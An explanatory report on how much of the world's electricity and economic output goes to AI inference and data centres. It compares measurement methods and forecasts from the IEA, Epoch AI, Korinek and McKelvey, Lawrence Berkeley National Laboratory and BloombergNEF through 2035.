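# Forecasts of AI inference and computing as shares of economic output and electricity use

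## What the two shares measure

Inference means running a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model to produce outputs, such as answers to questions, computer code or images. It uses electricity, and companies sell its results, so it accounts for a share of both the world's electricity use and its economic output. Both shares are small and growing fast. Forecasters disagree about how far they could rise, including whether inference could come to use most electricity or make up most of the economy.

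Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told an industry conference in 2025 that in theory "a significant fraction of the power on Earth" should at some point go to running AI, Windows Central reported. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to use around 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Altman gave no date and the IEA's figure includes data centres that do no AI work.

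### Terms and units

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs are good enough. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) group training with research and count everything that goes into making models: the main training run, later refinement, experiments, and the generation of artificial training data. Inference is the computing that produces outputs for use in other tasks. Compute means the capacity to perform computations, or the amount performed. Analysts measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, or as the equivalent number of standard chips, such as Nvidia's H100.

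Most training and inference happens in data centres, buildings that house servers, storage and network equipment, along with cooling and backup power. Servers use about 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre on average, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Cooling uses about 7% at efficient, very large sites and over 30% at less efficient sites that companies run for themselves. Figures for data-centre electricity normally include all of these uses, so the energy intensity of compute (electricity per unit of computation) depends on the building as well as the chips.

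Power is the rate of electricity use, and energy is the total used over time. A gigawatt (GW) of power running all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy, because a year has 8,760 hours. OpenAI had about 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing. At full power for a year, that capacity would use 16.6 TWh, or about 0.06% of world electricity consumption. Actual use would be lower, since computers rarely draw their maximum power around the clock. Converting announced gigawatts into a share of electricity use therefore requires an assumption about what fraction of maximum power the computers will draw on average.

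### Three nested electricity figures

Inference is part of AI's electricity use, which is part of data centres' electricity use. Data centres also run email, video streaming, online banking and file storage. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) uses IEA estimates to put the electricity use of all data centres at 485 TWh in 2025 and that of AI-focused ones at 155 TWh, just under a third. Inference used part of that 155 TWh.

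Nobody has measured how much of AI computing is inference. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts training at 30–40% of AI electricity, which leaves 60–70% for inference. Korinek and McKelvey found so little data that they assumed compute was split evenly between training and inference. Epoch AI estimated about the same split for OpenAI in 2025, with a larger share going to research and training in 2024. The consultancy Deloitte puts inference at a third of AI compute in 2023 and half in 2025, and predicted about two-thirds for 2026.

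Our World in Data considers it likely that inference uses most AI electricity, because training Grok 4, a fairly large model, took only about 0.2% as much electricity as all AI used in 2025. This evidence is thin because it covers one training run and leaves out preliminary experiments, which used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If training includes all the work of making models, inference probably used between 50% and 70% of AI electricity in 2025, or 0.3–0.4% of the world's electricity.

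The categories also do not fit perfectly inside one another. Some inference runs on phones and laptops, outside any data centre. "AI-focused" describes a building, and ordinary data centres do some AI work too. Chatbots account for only part of AI electricity use: Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for only 20–30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. AI's share is even harder to separate for individual countries, and Our World in Data's *Share of total electricity demand coming from data centers* (2026) warns that the data do not allow a separate estimate for AI.

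News coverage often attributes the electricity use of all data centres to AI alone. In June 2026 a United Nations University institute published a report on the environmental costs of AI. *AI could double electricity use by 2030* (The Hitavada, 2026) reported that AI could double its consumption to about 3% of the world's power use, and *AI could consume up 3% of world's electricity the UN warns* (Turnbull-McRae, 2026) also attributed the 3% to AI in its headline. But the report's starting point, 448 TWh in 2025 according to Moneywise, covers all data centres, and doubling it gives roughly the 3% that the IEA projects for all data centres in 2030. AI-focused sites make up about half of the IEA projection. The mistake is easy to make because AI accounts for most of the expected growth and agencies publish the data-centre total more often than its parts.

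Estimates of data centres' share of world electricity can differ for the same year because sources count different things. Our World in Data puts the share at 1.5% in 2025 because it divides by the 31,800 TWh that power stations generated. Dividing instead by the 28,600 TWh that users consumed, the figure in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, gives 1.7%. Power stations' own use and grid losses account for most of the difference between the two totals. Estimates of how much electricity data centres use vary more. S&P Global's estimate for 2025 is about 60% higher than the IEA's, partly because it includes cryptocurrency mining. Data centres' share of all energy is smaller than their share of electricity, because electricity makes up only about a fifth of the world's primary energy, which also includes fuel for vehicles, heating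 and industry.

### Four economic measures

"AI's share of the economy" can mean at least four things, and an invented example shows how much they can differ. In a very small country, an AI firm buys $100 million of chips from abroad. Over the year it also buys $10 million of electricity from a local hydroelectric company, pays its staff $15 million, and sells answers to a law firm for $60 million. The law firm combines the answers with its own lawyers' work and sells $200 million of legal advice to households. Nobody buys or sells anything else, and there are no taxes.

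Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything the country produces, without counting anything twice. Statisticians can calculate it by adding up each industry's value added, which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) defines as the industry's sales minus the cost of the inputs it buys from other industries. The power company adds $10 million, the AI firm $50 million ($60 million in sales minus $10 million for electricity) and the law firm $140 million. GDP is therefore $200 million, the same as the households' legal bill. The cost of the chips is not subtracted from the AI firm's sales, because chips are equipment that lasts for years and is not used up within a year.

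| Measure | What it counts for the AI firm | Amount | Compared with GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Chips bought this year | $100 million | 50% |
| Gross revenue | Sales of answers | $60 million | 30% |
| Value added | Sales minus electricity | $50 million | 25% |
| Income of compute owners | Value added minus staff pay | $35 million | 17.5% |

Strictly speaking, only value added gives the output share. Revenue is higher because it includes the cost of electricity, which already counts as the power company's output. The gap widens when more firms are involved. Suppose the AI firm rents its chips from a cloud company for $40 million, and the cloud company pays the power bill. The cloud company now adds $30 million and the AI firm $20 million, which still makes $50 million. But their combined revenue is $100 million, half of GDP, even though the same chips produce the same answers. The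 real industry is similar, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest. Adding the sales of cloud companies to those of AI developers therefore counts the same computing twice. Across a whole economy, total sales exceed GDP for the same reason. In the US, they were nearly double GDP, according to a staff analysis by the Joint Economic Committee Republicans (2014) in Congress, which calls this total gross output.

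Investment can also mislead because some of it buys imports. In the example the chips came from abroad, so the purchase adds $100 million to investment and the same amount to imports, which statisticians subtract, leaving GDP unchanged. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) made this correction for the United States in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. In the first quarter of 2025, technology investment appeared to contribute more than one percentage point to annualised GDP growth, but the contribution was almost 0.3 points once imported technology was excluded. An investment share is still a useful gauge of how much of its resources a country commits to computing. Epoch AI estimates one for the United States by adding above-trend spending on computers to spending on data-centre construction and networking equipment. Such a share is a ratio of spending to GDP, though, and some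 of the spending pays for other countries' output.

Statisticians record a household's ChatGPT subscription as final consumption, but they record a company's subscription for its staff as an intermediate input, which has no line of its own in a breakdown of GDP by type of spending. The $50 million that the law firm pays the AI firm is therefore included in the $200 million that households pay for advice, and only a breakdown by industry shows it separately. If the law firm bought the chips and ran a model itself, statisticians would count the same computations as legal services even in the breakdown by industry.

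Korinek and McKelvey propose to avoid this by treating all AI activity as if it took place on an island that trades with the human economy. The island's GDP is what it sells plus the new models it builds, minus everything it imports, including electricity and human labour. In the example, that comes to $35 million. Their "AI GDP" is narrower than ordinary value added in that it subtracts human labour, which brings it closer to the fourth measure, the income that goes to owners.

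That income is what remains of value added after pay and taxes. The BEA calls it gross operating surplus, where "gross" means that wear on equipment has not been deducted. If the chips last four years, replacing them takes $25 million of the $35 million, and the owners are better off by $10 million. Carpinelli and colleagues expect data centres to add much more to gross income than to net income in the actual accounts, because their equipment needs replacing so often. The surplus also combines the return on chips with the return on the models that run on them, so the income share of compute depends on whether an economist counts the models as part of compute.

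All four measures are in money, whereas the electricity share is in physical units, so the two can change at different rates. A firm that answers ten times as many questions at a tenth of the price per question has the same revenue as before. Korinek and McKelvey give the example of semiconductors, whose performance rose enormously over decades while the industry's share of GDP stayed modest and fairly stable, because each generation of chips cost much less for the same performance.

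### How a growing share adds up

A sector's share rises whenever the sector grows faster than everything else, but the share cannot compound forever because it cannot exceed 100%. The ratio of the sector to everything else, which is s/(1 − s) for a share s, has no upper limit. For example, a share of 10% is a ratio of 1 to 9, and a share of 50% is a ratio of 1 to 1.

The ratio grows at the difference between the two growth rates. This is exact when growth compounds continuously. With yearly rates, g for the sector and h for everything else, the ratio rises each year by a factor of (1 + g)/(1 + h), and the number of years it needs to reach a target is

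years = ln(target ratio ÷ starting ratio) ÷ ln((1 + g)/(1 + h)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The same formula serves for the output share, with growth in value added measured in money.

The starting share for data centres is about 1.7% of world electricity consumption, so the ratio of their use to all other use is 0.0173. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, their use grew by 17% in 2025 while total demand grew by 3%. Demand excluding data centres grew by about 2.8%. At these growth rates, the ratio rises by a factor of 1.17/1.028, or 1.138, each year. The share would reach 10% in roughly 14 years, when the ratio has grown 6.4-fold, and 50% in roughly 31 years, around 2056, when the ratio has grown 58-fold. The share would reach 90% another 17 years later.

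Compounding the share at its 2025 growth rate of about 13.6% would put it above 100% after 32 years, which is impossible. The method is wrong because total demand would not keep growing by only 3% a year as a part growing by 17% a year became most of it.

These dates are extrapolations, not forecasts. By the year of the 50% share, data centres would be using about 67,000 TWh, more than twice what the world consumed in 2025, and the formula does not account for whether anyone would build the power stations or pay for the computing. The dates also depend heavily on the growth rate. At 12% a year, the IEA's average for the five years to 2024, data centres would need 22 years to reach 10% and 47 to reach 50%. Later sections cover what would change the growth rate, including better chips, falling prices, slow construction and the physics of heat. Some change is certain, because the growth rates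 of 2025 cannot all continue together. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres grew by 50% that year, and at that pace they would be using more electricity within five years than the 17% path allows for all data centres combined.

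## How large the two shares are now

### Electricity

Data centres used 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, including about 0.5% (155 TWh) used by AI-focused sites. According to the IEA, electricity use grew that year by 17% at all data centres and by 50% at AI-focused ones. These rates imply that total use rose by about 70 TWh, with AI-focused sites accounting for about 52 TWh of the rise, and that use at all other data centres grew by about 6%. Simple chatbot questions explain little of the growth at AI-focused sites. The IEA estimates that answering every conventional internet search with a short AI text reply would take less than 4 TWh a year. Generating video or working through a long task in many steps can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a short text reply.

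The share is much higher in the United States. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. The team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that this use grew by 22% in 2025, to about 234 TWh, nearly half of the IEA's world total of 485 TWh. If all other US consumption had stayed flat, data centres' share would have risen to 5.7%. The 2025 figure is partly a projection, because the team's main shipment data stopped after the third quarter.

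The research firm BloombergNEF estimates that data centres use about 5.9% of US electricity, according to TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026). The Electric Power Research Institute's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) gives 4–5%. These estimates may not conflict, because both are dated only as "today" and data-centre use is growing by about a fifth a year, which changes the share by about one percentage point in twelve months.

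### From shipments to terawatt-hours

Operators disclose too little about their electricity use for anyone to add up the meter readings, so analysts work from equipment. Smith and colleagues start with market researchers' counts of the servers and AI chips shipped each year. They assume that an AI server lasts five years on average, which gives the number in operation: 30.9 million servers of all kinds in 2024, of which 4.2 million contained AI chips. For each type of server they then estimate

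average power = busy power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation),

where utilisation is the server's average computing load over the year as a fraction of its maximum. They multiply by the number of servers and the hours in a year, and add storage and networking equipment. Finally, they scale up the result for cooling and electrical losses. This last multiplier, called power usage effectiveness, averaged 1.45 across US data centres in 2024 but only 1.145 at those serving AI equipment.

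Suppose a server has a rated maximum of 10 kilowatts (kW), but draws 7 kW when fully busy and 2 kW when idle. At 80% utilisation, which Smith and colleagues assume for training, it averages 6 kW. At 20%, the level they assume inference will reach by 2030, it averages 3 kW. Inference servers are often idle because operators install enough of them to handle the busiest hours. Multiplying the number of these inference servers by their rated power would give more than three times their actual average draw.

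Utilisation is also among the least certain inputs. In the previous edition of the report, from 2024, the laboratory assumed 40% for inference. It cut that by at least half after several industry experts called it too high, but no published measurements support either figure. Idle power is also uncertain, though tests at Brookhaven National Laboratory support the assumption of 20% of rated power, and a hardware architect at a large chip company agreed with it. Other experts suggested that idle power could reach 50% where operators keep servers ready for quick replies. Raising both idle power and utilisation to 30% would increase the example server's average from 3 kW to 4.2 kW. When Smith and colleagues made the same change for all inference servers, their total for US data centres in 2030 rose by about a fifth.

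The shipment counts are themselves estimates. Market researchers work out the revenue from chip sales and divide it by a modelled average price to get the number of units. Chips that Google, Amazon and Meta design for their own use are especially hard to count because these companies rarely publish numbers. The dataset that Smith and colleagues use assigns all such chips to the United States, although Google runs some of its own in Europe and Asia, so the US total may be too high. The laboratory also lowered its estimates for 2023 and 2024, partly because new data gave lower counts of chips shipped in those years.

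Grid connection capacity is a poor substitute for this method because it overstates electricity use. Data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, an average of 22 GW. The laboratory roughly estimates that data centres use only about half the connection capacity they request, so these sites would have had connections for about 44 GW.

### From electricity to "AI GDP"

Korinek and McKelvey estimate the rental cost of AI computing from projections of US electricity use that Patel and colleagues made in 2024. Using the rated power of each type of AI chip and the mix of types in large computing clusters, they convert the electricity into GPU-hours, or hours of work by graphics processing units, the most common AI chips. They then multiply the hours for each type by its hourly rental price. The total counts computing that companies do on their own chips as if they had rented them.

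For example, a chip might draw 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and cooling, and rent for $2 an hour. A gigawatt-hour of electricity would run it for 714,000 hours, worth $1.43 million in rent. At 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $85,000. Spending estimated this way is therefore much larger than the power bill, and any percentage error in the electricity estimate becomes the same percentage error in spending.

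Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US compute spending was $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Divided by their estimates of computing capacity, these figures give an average price of $3.87 for an hour of H100-equivalent computing in 2023 and $2.34 in 2025. They use the lowest contract rate they can find for each type of chip and hold it constant over time, so the decline reflects newer chips that do more work per dollar. Constant prices would not suit 2026, when GPU-hour prices rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

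To estimate "AI GDP", the output of their imaginary AI island, from spending, they assign half of the compute to research and training and count it at cost as investment in new models. They assume companies sell the results of the other half for 1.5 times the cost of the computing, a markup they take from AI companies' gross margins. They then subtract the cost of electricity and human labour from the sum.

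| US, $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training compute | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| plus sales of AI services | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| minus electricity | 2.3 | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| minus labour | 1.9 | 4.7 | 11.3 |
| AI GDP | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |
| AI GDP as a share of US GDP | 0.15% | 0.35% | 0.81% |
| Inference alone as a share of US GDP | 0.09% | 0.21% | 0.48% |

The last two rows divide by US GDP of about $27.8 trillion, $29.3 trillion and $30.8 trillion. The inference row is the sales of AI services minus the cost of the labour that goes into them, half the electricity and half the data-centre labour. Value added normally includes wages, but adding labour back raises the 2025 shares only to 0.85% for the whole and 0.51% for inference. All amounts are in current dollars. Korinek and McKelvey also adjust for the falling price of inference, which makes growth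 look much faster but does not change these shares.

AI GDP in 2025 was an estimated $164 billion, about as large as the annual revenue of US passenger airlines, but AI companies received less than that from customers. Anthropic's revenue, for instance, was about $4.5 billion. Much AI computing serves people who pay nothing, or ranks posts and advertisements on social networks. The estimate includes all of this work at an assumed price because it is based on computing rather than sales.

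Two rough checks suggest that Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of US compute spending, $219 billion, is too high. At 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the estimate's power bill for 2025 would buy 140 TWh, which is 60% of the electricity that all US data centres used in Smith and colleagues' estimate and 90% of what AI-focused data centres used worldwide. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, had 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of the year. If everyone's computing cost as much per unit as OpenAI's, the world total would be $107–160 billion, well below the estimate for the United States alone. OpenAI's share was smaller earlier in the year, which would raise that range, and Korinek and McKelvey found that a separate estimate from chip sales agreed with theirs after allowing for its global coverage. If US spending had been $130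 billion, the same steps would put AI GDP at about 0.5% of GDP.

The assumed markup may also be too low. In 2025 Anthropic's revenue was about 1.7 times its spending on inference. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.3 billion and a compute and infrastructure expense of $8.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue was therefore 1.8 times an expense that appears to include research computing. If half of that expense went to inference, the markup would be 3.6. Few other users of AI chips are likely to earn as much on them. A markup of 2 across the whole industry would raise AI GDP to 1% of US GDP. A fair range for 2025 is therefore 0.5–1%, which includes Korinek and McKelvey's 0.8%.

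### Investment

Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI infrastructure was about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. That is about $250 billion at an annual rate. The figure matches the AI share of GDP only by coincidence, because investment covers the building of data centres and the AI share covers what they produce.

Epoch AI's estimate has three parts, covering computers, buildings and networking equipment. For computers, it starts with official figures for business investment in computers and related equipment. It extends the 2015–2022 trend in this investment's share of GDP to the present and attributes everything above the trend to AI. For buildings, it uses the Census Bureau's figures for data-centre construction. Official statistics do not separate data-centre networking equipment from other communications equipment, so Epoch AI estimates it from company accounts. Arista,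 a maker of network switches, had 19% of the world market for data-centre Ethernet switches in late 2025, and its revenue implies a market of about $36 billion a year. Epoch AI assigns 70% of that to the United States and adds an amount for another type of switch that Nvidia sells.

Computers are the largest and least certain part. Spending on AI was higher than the above-trend amount if companies cut ordinary computer purchases to pay for AI, and lower if ordinary purchases sped up for other reasons. The above-trend amount has closely followed US imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to American customers since mid-2023, which suggests that the error is not large. All computing infrastructure came to about 1.5% of GDP, and the difference is presumably mostly computers that businesses would have bought on the old trend.

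Higher percentages often come from dividing worldwide spending by the GDP of one country. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. This would equal 3% of US GDP but just under 1% of gross world product, and some of the money pays for data centres outside the US.

### How much of the computing is inference

Korinek and McKelvey had only anecdotal evidence for their equal split between inference and research. AI developers' accounts give firmer numbers, and most put inference below half. Epoch AI calculates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, or 40% of the total. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published their accounts when they went public. Inference was 21% of MiniMax's compute spending in the first three quarters of 2025 and 5% of Z.ai's in the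 first half. Only OpenAI was close to an even split. Final training runs make up less than half of non-inference spending, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, so a source that counts only these runs as "training" will report a much smaller share for it.

There is a theoretical reason to expect training and inference to use roughly equal amounts of compute over a model's lifetime. A developer can often reach the same performance either by training a model more or by letting it compute longer over each answer. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* considers a case in which ten times as much training compute allows ten times less inference compute. The product of the two amounts is then fixed, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. For example, 1 and 100 add up to 101, while 10 and 10 add up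 to 20. The result does not depend much on the exact trade-off. If about three times as much training compute allowed the same tenfold reduction in inference, total compute would be smallest with twice as much training as inference.

A model must be trained before anyone can use it, so inference spending lags behind training spending when budgets grow quickly. OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If a developer's training budget triples every year, and each model uses as much compute for inference as for training but does all its inference the year after, inference makes up only a quarter of the developer's compute in any given year. Fast growth could therefore explain why young companies spend so little on inference.

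The five AI developers with the most compute probably use less than half of the world's total, so developers' accounts do not describe AI computing as a whole. Much of the rest runs finished models, including freely available ones and the systems that choose what people see on social networks. Estimates for the whole industry therefore give inference a larger share. Smith and colleagues assume, based on figures from the market researcher Omdia, that training took about 35% of the power used by US AI servers in 2024 and inference about 65%. Futurum (2026), another market researcher, puts inference at 58.6% of spending on AI platform infrastructure in 2025, up from 26.1% in 2022. Its figure deserves less weight because the market it covers was worth only about $39 billion.

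Estimates of inference's share disagree partly because they measure shares of different things. The example server from earlier averages 6 kW in training and 3 kW in inference. If inference draws 65% of the power, it occupies 79% of the servers but performs only 48% of the computations, because its servers are idle most of the time. An estimate that computations are split equally is therefore compatible with an estimate that inference uses 65% of the electricity.

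Forecasts of the split in 2030 also differ. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that a model's lifetime inference will probably take about as much compute as its training. Smith and colleagues assume that training will fall to roughly 20% of AI server power by then, and Futurum projects that it will fall to 28% of spending. Epoch AI also expects the largest training runs of 2030 to use 1,000 times the compute of those in 2025, when one such run occupied about 2.5% of installed AI capacity. If capacity grew 2.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI projected, a single run of the same length would occupy nearly 40% of capacity in 2030, which would be hard to reconcile with a 20% share for all training. If capacity instead tripled each year, the rate Epoch AI later estimated for 2025, the run would occupy about 10%.

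The table shows how the 2025 figures change with the split, keeping Korinek and McKelvey's other assumptions.

| Inference's share of AI computing | World electricity used by inference | Inference in US AI GDP | Whole of US AI GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (Anthropic, 2025) | 62 TWh, 0.22% of total | $118 billion, 0.38% of GDP | $242 billion, 0.79% of GDP |
| 50% (Korinek and McKelvey) | 78 TWh, 0.27% | $147 billion, 0.48% | $251 billion, 0.81% |
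| 65% (Smith and colleagues, 2024) | 101 TWh, 0.35% | $191 billion, 0.62% | $264 billion, 0.86% |
| 80% (Smith and colleagues, 2030) | 124 TWh, 0.43% | $236 billion, 0.77% | $277 billion, 0.90% |

The inference figures double from the top row to the bottom, but AI GDP rises by only about 14% because it also counts research computing as output. An error in the split between inference and research computing therefore affects inference's share of the economy far more than AI's. All of these figures are quickly going out of date as AI grows. Anthropic's computing costs reached almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $6.8 billion for the whole of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

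## Forecasts of data-centre electricity to 2035

In the main forecasts, data centres use about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030 and between 2.5% and 7% in 2035. Their share is already higher in the United States, where the central forecasts range from about 8% to 12% in 2030, and one forecast reaches 20% in 2035.

The 3% comes from the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), which contains four cases. The Base Case is the agency's central projection. In the Lift-Off Case, people adopt AI faster and suppliers clear the shortages that now slow construction. In the Headwinds Case, AI earns less than investors hoped and construction slows. The High Efficiency Case has the same demand for digital services as the Base Case, but smaller models and other efficiency gains reduce the electricity needed. The 7% comes from BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a November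 report commissioned by Bloomberg Philanthropies.

Two of the US forecasts are separate work. Smith and colleagues extended their estimates of US consumption to 2030. The US capacity forecast in BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) dates from July, and *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) gives the matching shares of US electricity.

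| Forecast | Area | Year | Amount | Share of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA Base Case, April 2026 | World | 2030 | 945 TWh | about 3% |
| IEA Base Case, April 2026 | World | 2035 | 1,193 TWh | 3.1% (calculated) |
| IEA Lift-Off Case, April 2026 | World | 2035 | 1,637 TWh | 4.3% (calculated) |
| IEA High Efficiency Case, April 2026 | World | 2035 | 1,013 TWh | 2.6% (calculated) |
| IEA Headwinds Case, April 2026 | World | 2035 | 942 TWh | 2.5% (calculated) |
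| BloombergNEF, November 2026 | World | 2035 | 2,354 TWh | 7% |
| IEA Base Case, April 2026 | US | 2030 | 426 TWh (100 GW) | 7.7% (calculated) |
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | US | 2030 | 649 TWh | 11.8% |
| BloombergNEF, July 2026 | US | 2030 | 118 GW | about 12% |
| BloombergNEF, July 2026 | US | 2035 | 194 GW | 20% |

The calculated world shares are based on total electricity use growing by 3% a year from its 2025 level. The calculated US share is based on the same national total that Smith and colleagues use. BloombergNEF evidently expects the world total to grow more slowly. If its figure of 2,354 TWh for data centres is 7% of world electricity use, the world would use between 31,000 and 36,000 TWh in 2035, allowing for rounding. At 3% growth, the world would use 38,400 TWh, and 2,354 TWh would be 6% of that.

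BloombergNEF's world figure for 2035, 2,354 TWh, is nearly twice the IEA's Base Case and 44% above its Lift-Off Case, mostly because the two organisations expect different growth after 2030. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) puts the 2035 figure at almost four times current demand. That implies current demand of about 600 TWh and, if the starting year is 2025, growth of nearly 15% a year. Consumption in the IEA's Base Case grows by 14% a year until 2030, but then by less than 5% a year. Five more years at 14% would take it to 1,840 TWh, closing more than half of the gap. Most of the rest comes from BloombergNEF's higher starting point. The IEA calls its 2035 figures exploratory and thinks consumption after 2030 could be higher, because the shortages should ease by then.

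### Forecasts from equipment shipments

The IEA and Smith and colleagues both calculate future electricity use from forecasts of server shipments, using the same method as for current consumption. If AI servers last five years, nearly all of those running at the end of 2030 will have been shipped after 2025, so the result depends almost entirely on the shipment forecasts.

Short-term forecasts are easier because customers order chips in advance and factories can make only so many. But orders reach only six months to two years ahead, according to Smith and colleagues, and forecasts beyond that are much less certain. Recent forecasts of the number of AI chips shipped in 2030 were as much as half the earlier ones, while forecasts of revenue from the chips rose. Manufacturers are moving to fewer, larger and more expensive chips, and power rises with the total area of silicon rather than the number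 of chips, so a simple count would have wrongly suggested a collapse in electricity use. Analysts at IDC, the market researcher that supplies the shipment data, avoid this problem by forecasting advanced chips as equivalents of a single model, Nvidia's B300.

Smith and colleagues tested their central figure of 649 TWh by changing one assumption at a time. With 15% fewer AI chips, it falls to 578 TWh. If the chips last four years instead of five, it falls to 590 TWh. That is a drop of only 9%, because the stock of chips is growing fast and the oldest ones are a small part of it. If inference servers are busier and draw more power when idle, the figure rises to 782 TWh. Setting every uncertain input to its low or high value at once gives a range of 521–843 TWh, or 9.5–15.3% of US electricity.

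Forecasts that use the same method can still differ widely. The IEA and Smith and colleagues give similar figures for US data centres in 2025, at 224 and 234 TWh, but Smith and colleagues' forecast for 2030 is 223 TWh higher. More than a quarter of that gap comes from cooling and electrical losses, which Smith and colleagues expect to add 36% to the electricity that computing equipment uses in 2030, whereas the IEA expects 23%. Smith and colleagues link the gap to different forecasts of server and chip shipments. They also assign all custom-designed AI chips to the US and make no allowance for shortages of grid power. If they are right about the US and the IEA is right about everywhere else, data centres would use about 1,170 TWh worldwide in 2030, or 3.5% of the world's electricity. The figure would be lower if the IEA has already counted some of the extra US equipment in other countries.

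### Forecasts from announced projects

BloombergNEF's US forecast starts from data centres that developers have announced. Analysts estimate which will open and when, then add the expected capacity to what already exists.

BloombergNEF finds that the largest cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet) take 5.3 years to plan and build a data centre, while other developers take 8.4 years. If both kinds of company began planning a site in mid-2026, the first would open in late 2031 and the second in late 2034. Both sites would count towards a forecast for 2035 but not one for 2030, so a surge of new announcements raises the 2035 forecast more.

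It is harder to judge whether a project will open. In Texas, requests to connect large users of electricity, mostly data centres, rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, although the state's record peak demand is 85 GW. The IEA concludes that such requests alone are not a reliable guide to future demand. A director of the American Public Power Association told Utility Dive that developers commonly propose one project in several neighbouring areas, so the same data centre can appear in several utilities' forecasts.

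Utilities can gauge how many requests for power are serious by requiring financial commitments from large customers. When Ohio Power did this, its list of requests shrank from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF. S&P Global (2025) reported that Ohio Power's parent company, AEP, had firm commitments for 24 GW of new demand by 2030, including 18 GW from data centres, compared with 190 GW of possible additional demand. The supply of chips also limits how much demand can grow. London Economics International, a consultancy, calculated that meeting US projections of data-centre demand for 2030 would require 90% of the world's chips, which it called unrealistic, according to Utility Dive.

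In BloombergNEF's list, companies that have never built a data centre are developing 52 of the 100 largest US projects, which add up to 87 GW. For the median large project in late 2025, planned capacity was 8.7 times that of the largest site its developer had completed.

However, US data-centre capacity reached 47 GW at the end of 2025, 16% more than BloombergNEF had forecast, according to Utility Dive's *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (2026). This is weak evidence about its forecasts for the 2030s, because sites that opened in 2025 were already well advanced when BloombergNEF made its forecast, while many of those due in 2035 are still only plans.

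### Forecasts from projected AI compute

Another method is to project the world's total AI compute and work out how much power it needs. In April 2025, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) did this for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. It projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100 chips in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

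That rate has two parts. Performance per unit of chip area rises 1.35-fold a year, the historical trend. The area of AI chips produced rises 1.65-fold a year. Dean derived this second figure from growth in capacity for making high-speed memory and joining it to the processors, the two manufacturing steps that seemed most likely to limit output. Capacity for each would double every year, but each generation of chips would be harder to make, which reduces the growth by a factor of 1.2.

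Dean then multiplied compute by the power each H100 equivalent needs, including cooling. That power falls from 750 watts in 2025 to 550 watts in 2027 as chips become more efficient. The 60 million H100 equivalents produced in 2027 would therefore need 33 GW. Adding the 29 GW already in use at the end of 2026 gives 62 GW worldwide, of which about 50 GW would be in the US.

Dean put the US part at around 3.5% of the country's power capacity. Its share of electricity use could be higher, because power stations on average produce far less than their maximum. If the AI data centres ran at half their maximum power, they would use 219 TWh a year, or more than 5% of the electricity the US consumed in 2024.

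AI data-centre capacity has grown faster since April 2025 than Dean expected. The forecast for the end of 2025 was 15 GW, but Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026. The IEA's figure of 155 TWh for AI-focused sites in 2025 also implies more than 15 GW, because it equals an average draw of 18 GW over the year, and capacity must have been well above that. A rough calculation from OpenAI's 1.9 GW, which was 10–15% of the world's AI compute, gives only 13–19 GW. This is probably too low, because OpenAI is likely to have newer and more efficient chips than the average user.

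Dean's power figure was therefore too low, perhaps by half. Epoch AI estimates that compute grew about threefold in 2025, also faster than the 2.1-fold growth Dean forecast. Dean's forecast that the leading AI company would spend $16 billion on computing in 2025 matched what OpenAI reportedly spent. Overall, AI progressed at about 65% of the pace predicted in the scenario, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

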